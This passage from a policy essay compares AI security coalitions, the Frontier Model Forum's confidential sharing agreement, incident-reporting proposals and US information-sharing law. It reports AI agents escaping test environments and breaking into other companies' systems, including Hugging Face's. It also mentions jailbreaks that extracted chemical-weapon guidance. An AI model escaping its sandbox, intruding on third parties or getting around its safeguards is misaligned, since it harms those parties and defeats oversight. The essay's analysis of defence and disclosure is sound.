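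However, the founders seem to have set the coalition's scope by the division between security teams, who protect systems from attackers, and the teams who decide what a model should produce, rather than by how hazardous each topic is. They excluded bias, hallucinations and misinformation, which are mostly safe to discuss in public, but kept prompt injection and the extraction of confidential training data, where an unpublished method could do real damage. Cisco's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* supports this reading, since it presents the coalition as complementing existing initiatives by concentrating on how organisations can use AI securely.

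The founders seem to have chosen the scope themselves, though probably for reasons other than hazard. But the scope does not explain everything that is missing, because CoSAI could collect unfixed flaws in AI systems within its charter, and probably reports of large-scale abuse as well. OASIS's rules may well matter for these, because they would make such a collection public. The exception for vulnerabilities would not apply, since it covers only flaws in OASIS's own work.

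The best evidence that something held CoSAI back is the gap between what it planned and what it published. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* promises education on how AI finds vulnerabilities, recommendations for preventing abuse of public language models, and guidance on building red teams, which attack a system to test it. It also proposes work on responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. In its July 2026 review, CoSAI (2026) listed six publications from its second year, and none of their titles named any of these subjects.

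I don't put much weight on this gap. Volunteer projects often drop planned papers, and the defenders paper does include a short passage on red teams. CoSAI could also have published safe, general guidance on all four subjects, as it has on other topics. A record of OASIS refusing members' requests for a private channel would be stronger evidence, but there is no obvious trace of one in CoSAI's public documents.

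### The same companies in a closed forum

The charter names the Frontier Model Forum among five organisations that CoSAI hoped to work with and avoid duplicating. All six members of this closed forum also back CoSAI. Google and Microsoft were founding premier sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the other founders. Meta joined in February 2026, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026).

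In that announcement, Omar Santos of Cisco, who co-chairs CoSAI's governing board, welcomed Meta as evidence that "AI security is best addressed through open collaboration". Meta also belongs to the Forum, which suggests that it does not favor open collaboration for every kind of security information.

Given the overlap, the six companies do not need CoSAI to exchange information confidentially. An Anthropic engineer who learns that a competitor's model helps with a pathogen can report this to the Forum. The engineer would probably do so even if CoSAI had a private channel, because the Forum has fewer members, which makes a leak less likely. This fits the hypothesis that companies choose to take their sensitive work outside CoSAI.

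The shared membership does not prove the hypothesis. Large technology companies join many industry groups, so six of them could belong to both bodies without planning a division of labour. They might also use the Forum specifically because OASIS's rules rule out CoSAI, but the membership lists would look the same either way. The charter shows that the founders knew about the Forum, but it contains nothing about which body should handle which information.

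We can also infer little from the overlap about the other partners, who are the large majority. Trend Micro and Zscaler sell security products and presumably see attacks on AI systems that the model developers miss. They are not in the Forum, so a confidential channel at CoSAI might be more useful to them than to Google. They could still send warnings directly or make separate agreements, but using a group that already meets is more convenient.

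### Why open guidance is useful anyway

The third attack in Srinivasan and Rao's talk shows that companies using AI services need published advice. In August 2025, attackers broke into Drift, an AI chatbot service, and stole the digital tokens that connected it to its customers' Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records. Over ten days they searched the records of more than 700 organisations, including Cloudflare, Workday and Zscaler. No alarm went off because every request came through a connection that the customers trusted.

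None of those three belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and a body of six AI developers could hardly admit 700 of their customers and stay confidential. The victims could have used ordinary advice to give an agent access only to what it needs, make its credentials expire quickly, and monitor what it does. CoSAI publishes this kind of advice, and an organisation can follow it without revealing anything to a competitor or asking permission.

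Some of CoSAI's work would fail if it were secret. A signature on a model is useful only if the publisher's and the user's software handle it the same way. In April 2026, according to Srinivasan and Rao, only NVIDIA's model catalogue and IBM's Granite models were signed in the format CoSAI promotes, and nearly 45 per cent of models still used the pickle file format. Wider adoption depends on thousands of developers who take no part in CoSAI.

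Open licences also let other groups pass the guidance on. Molloy and Wampler (2025) summarised CoSAI's paper in *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, for readers of a guide from the AI Alliance, another open coalition. By July 2026, CoSAI's steering committee had added the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance, both among the five organisations in the charter, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. CoSAI did not list the Frontier Model Forum among the new members.

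However, CoSAI's defenders depend on what AI developers choose to reveal. The charter called for spending on defence to rise as models made major advances in cyberattacks, so someone has to tell defenders when an advance has happened. The developers usually know first, from tests on unreleased models. CoSAI could write about Mythos Preview's escape because Anthropic had described it in a public system card. If a developer shared a similar result only inside a closed forum, CoSAI's workstream could not base its public advice on it.

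## The AI Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance

CoSAI mostly publishes guidance that is of little use to attackers. Two other coalitions, the AI Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance, make the bolder claim that openness is itself a defence. Their names are easy to confuse, but they have separate histories.

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies. The Linux Foundation was a founding member, not the host. The founders promised benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools. The alliance also publishes guides for developers, including the one for which Molloy and Wampler summarised CoSAI's paper on the Model Context Protocol. None of this requires members to exchange unpublished flaws. The catalogue is a low-hazard topic, much like model signing, but evaluation could be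 more hazardous, because a test of whether a model can help with a pathogen contains questions and reference answers that a weapon-builder would want to read.

### NVIDIA's alliance and its new host

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 36 partners at launch besides NVIDIA. A week later, the alliance had more than 120 members.

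The Linux Foundation was at first one of the alliance's partners. On 2 September it announced that it had taken over governance to give the work a neutral home, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). The alliance's website now carries the banner of the Linux Foundation's projects. NVIDIA had good reason to want a neutral host, since it sells the chips that companies need to run open models on their own machines.

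The alliance invites governments, industry and researchers to join, but most developers of the best-known closed models have not. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members. Google and Meta are also missing from the partners listed in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, although Meta had just signed an open letter in favour of open models. Amazon and Microsoft are the only partners from the six-member Frontier Model Forum. The four absent companies hold much of the hazardous information about frontier models.

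So far the alliance mostly publishes tools. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists dozens of them, including Garak, which scans language models for data leaks and ways around their safeguards, and Cedar, Amazon's language for specifying what an agent may do. Some existed long before the alliance or belong to another organization. Cisco, for example, had already donated Project CodeGuard to CoSAI in February.

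The alliance's overall purpose is less clear. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that he was "still waiting" for NVIDIA and the head of the Linux Foundation to work it out.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

One project is more definite. On 4 August the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents in which AI agents do something harmful or nearly do. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the first version. Although the exchange depends on confidentiality, the alliance is drafting its rules in a public GitHub repository, and Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invites anyone to open issues and submit changes.

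The immediate cause was a series of incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) says members would have to report when an AI system gets into a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also have to report certain near misses. These requirements would apply regardless of intent. Under the draft, "Believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident", but the member must still report it.

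The proposed timetable runs as follows:

- The member tells affected organisations as soon as possible, and tells customers within 72 hours if there is a credible exposure of their data.
- Within four business days it sends SAFE an initial report in confidence.
- Within 30 days it publishes a preliminary factual account, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints".
- Within 90 days it gives an update on what it has fixed.

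Members would also preserve the evidence, which THE Journal lists as prompts, logs, the agent's calls to outside tools, the versions of the model and its safeguards, credentials, human approvals and a complete timeline. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compared this record to an aircraft's flight recorder. It is unclear how much of it would go into the report itself, which matters because a full trace of an agent breaking into a server is also a set of instructions for breaking into that server and perhaps others like it.

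SAFE would look for recurring failures in the reports and turn them into tests, detection rules, recommended settings and advice. The draft's suggestions for agents that reach real systems by accident include blocking all outgoing network connections by default, keeping a list of permitted targets, and stopping the agent automatically when it is unclear what the agent may access.

SAFE was still a proposal in September, so all of these terms could change. But the draft shows that a coalition devoted to openness wanted a private channel within days of the coalition's launch, and that the Linux Foundation was willing to publish the plan and then host the coalition. An OASIS project could not run such a channel under the current Open Project Rules.

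### Who reads the reports and who decides what to publish

According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance would analyse the reports. The Linux Foundation adds that SAFE should have independent governance so that no single vendor controls its findings. Neither source specifies who would read the reports. Foundation staff would be neutral but might lack the expertise, while engineers seconded from member companies would have the expertise but work for the reporting company's competitors.

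SAFE's designers modeled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots confidentially report their own mistakes. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues that the aviation system works because pilots report to NASA, which neither regulates them nor competes with their employers. SAFE has no such intermediary, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

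Pilots who report promptly also get limited immunity for inadvertent violations, whereas SAFE offers no legal protection to a company that admits to a damaging incident. Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of the alliance's security firms, which routinely exchange information about attackers, but it is harder to believe of an AI developer whose own agent has just broken into another company. Such a developer also holds the best evidence. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the victim can report what happened on its own servers, but the agent's prompts and reasoning stay with whoever was running it. OpenAI has no duties under SAFE unless it joins.

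Accascina also objects to how publication is handled, since the reporting company has an interest in calling an embarrassing fact dangerous. Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential and the lessons from them become public, with narrow exceptions that expire and that someone other than the company can review. The company could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it could not decide alone whether publication is safe.

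A fixed expiry date seems right for most incidents. It would also suit the Linux Foundation, whose antitrust policy limits what members may withhold from non-members. It makes less sense for the rare report whose lesson is itself dangerous and for which nobody has a remedy.

### The argument for openness

The alliance argues that companies came to trust open-source software because anyone could inspect it, find its flaws and repair them, whereas outsiders may never learn that a closed system has failed. The Linux Foundation applies this reasoning to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run. It also wants openness for "harnesses", the software around a model that lets it access information and take actions. The alliance argues that if a few companies control all the capable models, a failure at one of them affects everyone.

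NVIDIA's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's defenders tried to analyse the intrusion with closed AI tools, which blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The defenders then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which helped them contain the attack.

The example shows a real problem, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the alliance draws from it. GLM 5.2 could not tell defenders from attackers either. It helped because nobody else could block its use, which would also benefit an attacker. Closed developers could instead give vetted defenders a version of their models with fewer refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic already run restricted programmes of this kind for finding software flaws.

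The example also concerns a model that was already public. Once anyone can download a model, defenders lose nothing by using it, and they would be at a disadvantage if only attackers did. Releasing the next, more capable model needs a separate justification because it gives attackers something they did not have. Publishing findings about flaws, attackers or dangerous capabilities also needs its own justification in each case.

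### Vulnerabilities

Open tools for finding flaws help attackers as much as defenders. Cloudflare, Capital One and Visa have released AI systems that search code for vulnerabilities, and criminals can use them on other people's code. Finding a flaw is also now much quicker than fixing it, and an attacker needs only one that works. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, all of which the maintainers have to read.

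The alliance replies that wide access lets many more people look for flaws and fix them. Máirín Duffy of Red Hat cites the open-source maxim that many eyes make bugs shallow, and adds that there are now "AI eyes on the code". Duffy thinks open-source software would become more secure than closed software if AI could fix bugs as fast as it finds them.

Patches give defenders an advantage here, but only if someone writes them. Robinson estimates that 16 to 40 per cent of open-source projects are abandoned or retired yet still in use. For those projects, a public scanner may help attackers for years before anyone fixes the flaws it finds.

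The alliance does not propose to publish flaws before their fixes. It says it will build on OpenSSF's work and on Akrites, a Linux Foundation programme that keeps reported flaws confidential while maintainers repair them. Its position on vulnerabilities is therefore close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, with the tools public from the start and each flaw made public later. This division is sensible and probably the strongest part of the alliance's case.

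### Misuse intelligence

Publishing misuse intelligence also informs attackers. NVIDIA answers that attackers move quickly and defenders can keep up only by pooling what they know. It says collective defence becomes "a force multiplier" when "trusted ecosystems share threat intelligence openly". But sharing within a trusted group is different from sharing openly, and the alliance has chosen to share SAFE's raw reports only within a trusted group.

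It is harder to decide what SAFE could safely publish afterwards. Some defences work just as well when attackers know about them. For example, an agent with no outgoing network connection cannot reach a stranger's server, even if its operator or an intruder has read the rule. Other defences, such as a rule for spotting accounts that split up a forbidden request, depend on attackers not knowing about them. SAFE's draft says it might publish detection rules, which will need more care than recommended settings.

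Members can also share detection tools without sharing what those tools find. Uber released parts of the system it uses to reconstruct what its AI agents did, from the first prompt to the final outcome. The system handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Other companies can install the software and keep their own records private, so the release reveals little about any particular attacker.

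SAFE would collect only some information about misuse. A criminal's use of an AI agent to break into a company would seem to trigger a report, since intent is irrelevant. But a developer that bans a group of accounts for asking about nerve agents would have nothing to report under the events Axios lists, because no system was entered and no data was lost.

### Dangerous capabilities

The same gap would exclude the engineer's pathogen finding in the earlier example, because the model only answered questions. SAFE would be a confidential channel on an open host, but it covers what agents do to computer systems.

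Open-weight models make the problem more acute, because publishing the weights publishes the capability itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited concern about people turning such models into weapons as the reason for not joining the alliance, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. He also called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest too. The alliance's supporters agree with many of the facts behind the concern. The Linux Foundation accepts that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, and NVIDIA accepts that people can remove a model's safeguards.

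They reply that closed models carry risks too, that keeping weights secret does not stop a determined attacker, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This is somewhat persuasive for cyberattacks, because the skill needed to break into a server also helps defenders find the hole to close and, after an intrusion, work out what the attacker did. Still, the developer of a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off accounts, which will stop some attackers, even if not the most determined.

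The reply is much weaker for biological weapons. A model that could help design a pathogen does not protect a hospital from one, and defences such as vaccines and DNA screening do not require everyone to have that model. NVIDIA's founding statement discusses misuse almost entirely in terms of cyberattacks and does not mention biology. Yet NVIDIA's August list of open contributions includes BioNeMo, a family of models for healthcare and the life sciences that it releases with weights, datasets and training techniques. A general defence of open weights ought to cover models of this kind, although BioNeMo's presence on the list does not show that it is dangerous.

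NVIDIA's proposed safeguards are clear rules against malicious use, rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation. Evaluation before release could catch a dangerous model, but this helps only if the developer is willing to withhold it, and the founding statement sets no threshold for doing so. After release, remediation depends on users installing a safer version, and someone who wants the dangerous one can keep their copy.

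## The Frontier Model Forum's confidential sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has a channel for the engineer's pathogen finding, which CoSAI and the Open Secure AI Alliance's incident exchange lack. Six AI developers support this non-profit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to tell one another in confidence about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

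Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum had a mandate from its launch to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. CoSAI launched a year after the Forum, so OASIS's rules are unlikely to be why these companies wanted a closed forum. However, by the time they signed the agreement, all of them except Meta had also helped found CoSAI.

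### What members can share

The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with its members' experts and lawyers. It also ran trial briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about threats. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block.) The agreement covers three categories of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out:

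- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws are anything that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples include jailbreaks, data poisoning and adversarial inputs, which someone has built to make a model misbehave.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about suspected attackers and their methods.
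- "Capabilities of concern" could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

The pathogen finding fits the third category, and also the first if the engineer's questions got around a safeguard. If the engineer worked for one of the six companies, the employer could tell the other five, and each could try the same questions on its own models. The agreement would not help an engineer who worked for one of CoSAI's many other partners.

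The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, and its public descriptions mention no duty to report any particular finding and no deadline for reporting. A member could apparently withhold an embarrassing finding about its own model. The Alliance's draft exchange, by contrast, would require an initial report within four business days.

### Permitted uses

The brief lists nine permitted uses of shared information. Members can use it to detect threats, prepare for incidents, improve safeguards, monitor for misuse and find flaws in their own systems. They can also use it to design evaluations, do safety research, write internal safety policies and develop safer models, for example by generating artificial training data to fix a known safety gap. The Forum attaches limits to most of these uses, such as "for safety and security purposes only".

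A company that shares information through the Forum keeps some control over it, at least formally, whereas a contributor to an OASIS project licenses the material to everyone. In practice, limits on the use of information about dangerous capabilities are presumably hard to enforce. Suppose Google told Meta that an unreleased model could plan a difficult chemical synthesis. Meta's safety team could properly write a test for the same ability, but Meta would also have learned roughly how good Google's next model was at chemistry. Managers who knew that could hardly ignore it when planning their own products. Sharing a jailbreak would reveal much less about a competitor's plans.

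The limits probably also protect against antitrust claims. The Linux Foundation can defend cooperation between competitors partly by pointing to its public results, but the Forum needs another defence for what it keeps private. Prices, customers and launch dates fall outside all three categories, and members may not use what they learn for general product improvement.

The Forum says it has built "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it gives few details. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three updates on the agreement but does not include the contract. Outsiders therefore can't tell who checks that members respect the limits, what happens if one doesn't, or whether a company can share an item with only some members.

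### Results of the first year

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" (collections of attacks on safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The May brief adds that the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

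The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing the models. Dual-use prompts are requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, a question about how a toxin affects nerves might come from a medical student or a poisoner. The datasets could well be more hazardous than the guidance, since a good test would show where the line lies between safe and dangerous answers.

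One of the Forum's next aims was to share tools and resources that are "too sensitive to release publicly given their associated information hazards". It would apparently share these only with trusted recipients, much as Microsoft's researchers did with their data on redesigned toxins.

The Forum publishes plenty of other work, including briefs on biosafety thresholds and on security for AI agents. In November 2026 it proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. The scale takes account of what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Publishing the scale while keeping collections of jailbreaks private makes sense, and shows that a closed forum also separates its work by hazard and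 doesn't need an open host for the safe part.

The Forum has not published how many items members exchanged, how quickly anyone fixed a flaw, or any case that an outsider could check. The trial briefings come closest to such a case, but they took place before the agreement and concerned work that the companies made public. In February the Forum said it aimed to share more about the dual-use material later in the year, and in May it promised updates on the sharing programme "over the coming months". As of September, its *Publications* page listed nothing on information sharing after the May brief.

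Confidentiality explains why the Forum withholds the jailbreaks themselves, but it is a poor reason to withhold statistics such as the number of reports in a year or the median time to a fix. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these, while outsiders would learn how much members use the channel. There is good evidence that the agreement exists and that members have used it, but the only evidence that it has made models safer comes from the Forum's own statements.

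### Sharing information about copied models

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) is the most specific outside account of the exchange. It reported on 6 April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which they have an obvious commercial reason to stop. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher". It is adversarial when the developer does this without permission, in breach of the teacher's terms of service.

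Bloomberg attributed the report to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Forum's documents make the report plausible but do not confirm it. Six weeks earlier, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) had called such copying a growing concern for safety and security, but the May brief on information sharing does not mention distillation. In June the Forum's executive director testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". This suggests the Forum's lawyers were still unsure how much members could legally share.

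Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, even uses distillation as its main example of antitrust fears preventing a coordinated response. Both accounts can be true, since companies could share signs that someone is copying their models but hesitate to act jointly.

The Forum argues that copying a model is a safety risk because the copy can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could speed up their AI development this way, and that state-linked attackers could then use the resulting models against the United States. If the copier releases the model openly, criminals can use it too.

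This argument is serious when the copied abilities are dangerous, but much weaker when a competitor copies a model's skill at writing advertisements. The original developer loses money in both cases, and the same detection method would probably catch both copiers.

Still, some of this exchange fits the agreement. A company that opens accounts under false names to get around a ban is seeking unauthorised access, which the agreement treats as a threat. A paying customer who trains a small model on a few thousand answers is a harder case. Protecting a member's sales is not among the nine permitted uses, so the exchange complies only as far as the safety argument holds.

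How members use the information matters more for antitrust purposes. OpenAI might warn Anthropic about a pattern of requests, and Anthropic might then decide for itself whether to block the accounts. But if the companies agreed that none of them would serve a particular start-up, the agreement would look like a boycott by the start-up's competitors, even if they called it a security measure. There is no public evidence that they have done this, but public records don't rule it out.

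### What the law protects

The United States has a law meant to encourage companies to exchange security warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical signs of an attack, or "defensive measures" against one. It applies to exchanges between companies as well as those with the government. Companies that follow its rules get several protections:

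- They have limited liability for sharing the information. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* also lists protection from antitrust claims.
- Members of the public can't obtain information that companies give the government under the Act by filing a freedom of information request.
- According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the Act also protects legal privilege and restricts how regulators use the information.

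The Act is in force but will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again. It first expired on 30 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). Congress revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again for several days at the end of January, and then extended it, first to 30 September 2026 and later to the current December date.

*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, while the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, whose past work he regards as a threat to free speech.

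A lapse makes companies' lawyers nervous, although sharing remains legal and a private confidentiality agreement still binds the companies that signed it. Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security firm Suzu Labs, said that some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the 2025 lapse (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). The Forum's February 2026 update does not mention an interruption.

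Even a permanent Act would cover only part of the Forum's work, because Congress wrote it for attacks on computer systems. The statute defines a cybersecurity threat by its effect on an information system or the data in it. An attempt to steal a model's weights or plant a back door in its software clearly qualifies. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent is a much less clear case. It defeats a safeguard, but the system keeps running, nobody has stolen or altered any data, and the danger comes from what the user does with the answer.

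The pathogen finding would be even harder to protect, especially if the model helped without a jailbreak, because there would be no attack to report. The statute also excludes conduct that solely violates consumer terms of service, so a company that shared evidence of copying would need to show something more, such as a break-in or perhaps fraudulent accounts.

The Act therefore gives the most protection to material that security companies already exchange routinely, and the least to the information about dangerous capabilities that makes the Forum unusual. To share that information, members have to rely on their contract and on general antitrust law. They could ask the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department for an opinion in advance, but Just Security points out that these often take months, which is far too slow for a jailbreak that already works on a public model. Export controls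 are another complication, because the exclusion for published information doesn't cover private exchanges with engineers abroad.

### The chance of a leak

One clear advantage of the Forum's small size is that it makes leaks less likely. If each of the *n* members that receive an item independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

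This chance of a leak is about 6% with six members, 36% with 45 (roughly the number of CoSAI's partners), and 70% with 120 (about the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance a week after its launch). Six members that exchange 20 items face the same 70% chance that at least one will leak.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the members' risks are probably not independent. If all the members use the same platform, one break-in could expose every copy. They may also use the same security software or face the same foreign intelligence service. If each member's own risk stays at 1% but leaks tend to happen together, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where either every member leaks or none does, the chance is 1% however many members there are. If no two members ever leaked the same item, the chance would be 6% for six members and 45% for 45.

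Each member's risk of a leak may also depend on the size of the group, because a leaker can expect to be harder to find among 45 members than among six. Smaller companies may have weaker security, although a large company might pass an item to many more employees. Thieves would also try harder to steal an especially valuable item, so a single percentage for every member and item is too simple.

Posting an item to a public mailing list discloses it with certainty, even if every subscriber is honest and careful, because anyone can read the archive. A private channel with a 36% chance of a leak would still be safer.

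Secrecy depends on how many members receive an item, so the calculation also does not show that a coalition of 45 is too large to handle secrets. If OASIS allowed private channels, CoSAI could restrict a report to the six companies best able to use it. CoSAI would still have to decide which developers to leave out, and any of them might keep running a model with the reported flaw.

### Objections to the Forum

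The six members are competitors, so sharing information privately gives them an opportunity to collude. They might use safety as a reason to exclude a cheaper rival, or learn enough about one another's models to compete less hard. The Forum replies that it protects intellectual property, complies with antitrust law, and limits both what members share and how they use it. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders cannot check how they work in practice. An independent auditor could check a sample of exchanges without publishing them. Clearer official guidance would also help, since uncertainty about what is allowed can deter companies from sharing useful warnings without doing much to stop a company determined to misuse the channel.

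Others object to the lack of public scrutiny. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, want members to make heavy use of the Forum's channel and to publish how much they use it. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for AI developers, and Barton-Cooper has looked for jailbreaks independently.)

The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear being penalized or sued for it. It distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities of a specific event, and warns against rules that would automatically require a company to report anything it shares. Having no automatic duty to report is reasonable for a vague early warning, but for a serious finding it would leave five competitors better informed than the government unless a separate law required a report or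 the company chose to make one. Neither argument justifies keeping the annual totals secret.

The exclusion of outside researchers seems to be a more practical problem. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper could have posted the method publicly to get attention, but anyone could then have used it until the company fixed the flaw.

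OpenAI and Anthropic pay selected researchers to find jailbreaks that produce help with such weapons, but the researchers must sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may then tell another whose models have the same flaw. The Forum could solve this problem for its members, because the first company could pass the report to the other five, but the researcher would have no way of knowing whether it had.

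Anthropic has a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar programmes for other dangers, and eventually an independent clearing house. The clearing house would take reports from anyone, check them, warn every affected developer under an embargo, and publish statistics on how long fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has done much the same for software since 1988.

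This would be a clear improvement for jailbreaks that developers can fix. It would help less with a dangerous capability that remains after the fix, because even a general account published when an embargo ends might reveal too much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly allow for this, since they would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

Other developers are also outside the agreement. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, as Just Security notes, and neither are any start-ups or smaller companies. A jailbreak that works on Google's model may work on theirs too, and an attacker can choose a model that nobody has fixed. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It was still working on this in May and had not announced any participants by September.

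### The proposed AI center

A government-backed body could reach more companies. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, where companies warn each other about attacks. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the job jointly to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center, and the White House office of the national cyber director.

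The center does not appear to have opened. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that on 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of the federal cybersecurity agency described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could not give a completion date.

The White House has since created other groups. In July it announced one in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). By November it was promoting an AI task force, but Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously* that CISA, the cybersecurity agency, had been absent from public discussion of it. Experts told Geller that this absence could make it harder for the task force to work with operators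 of critical infrastructure.

Some organisations that already share information oppose starting another body. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, argued for using existing centers. Meserole likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Both run channels that a new center might compete with, but they have a point about speed, given how long the government has taken.

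A new center would be most useful to developers and security companies that cannot join the Forum. It would probably help less with the pathogen finding, because the Action Plan describes the center's subject as "AI-security threat information", which suggests attacks that target or use computer systems, and because the 2015 Act would protect few exchanges about biology. A center open to dozens of companies would also have to limit who received its most dangerous reports.

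## The Linux kernel's private security list and the broken embargoes of 2026

The Frontier Model Forum keeps its secrets by admitting few members and binding them with a contract. The Linux kernel project has neither protection, and its developers work mostly on public mailing lists. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps each user's programs separate from other users' programs. Most people get it from a distributor such as Red Hat, Debian or Ubuntu, which packages the developers' code with other software and sends out updates. A serious flaw therefore has to be fixed first by the kernel's developers and then by every distributor, and attackers can read the developers' fix before all the distributors have released their updates.

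### Two private lists with different clocks

Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in the kernel emails the maintainers of the affected code and usually copies security@kernel.org. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* describes that address as a private list of security officers who check reports and help with fixes. The officers ask for a reproducer, a program or set of steps that triggers the flaw. They also welcome a working exploit, which uses the flaw to gain something an attacker wants, and promise not to release it without the finder's consent unless it is already public.

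The security team is not a formal body, so it can't sign a non-disclosure agreement. It does promise to keep everything except the released fix confidential "in perpetuity", including the original report, the discussion and the finder's identity, unless the finder agrees otherwise. The finder or an affected company can ask the team to hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow time for testing and large rollouts.

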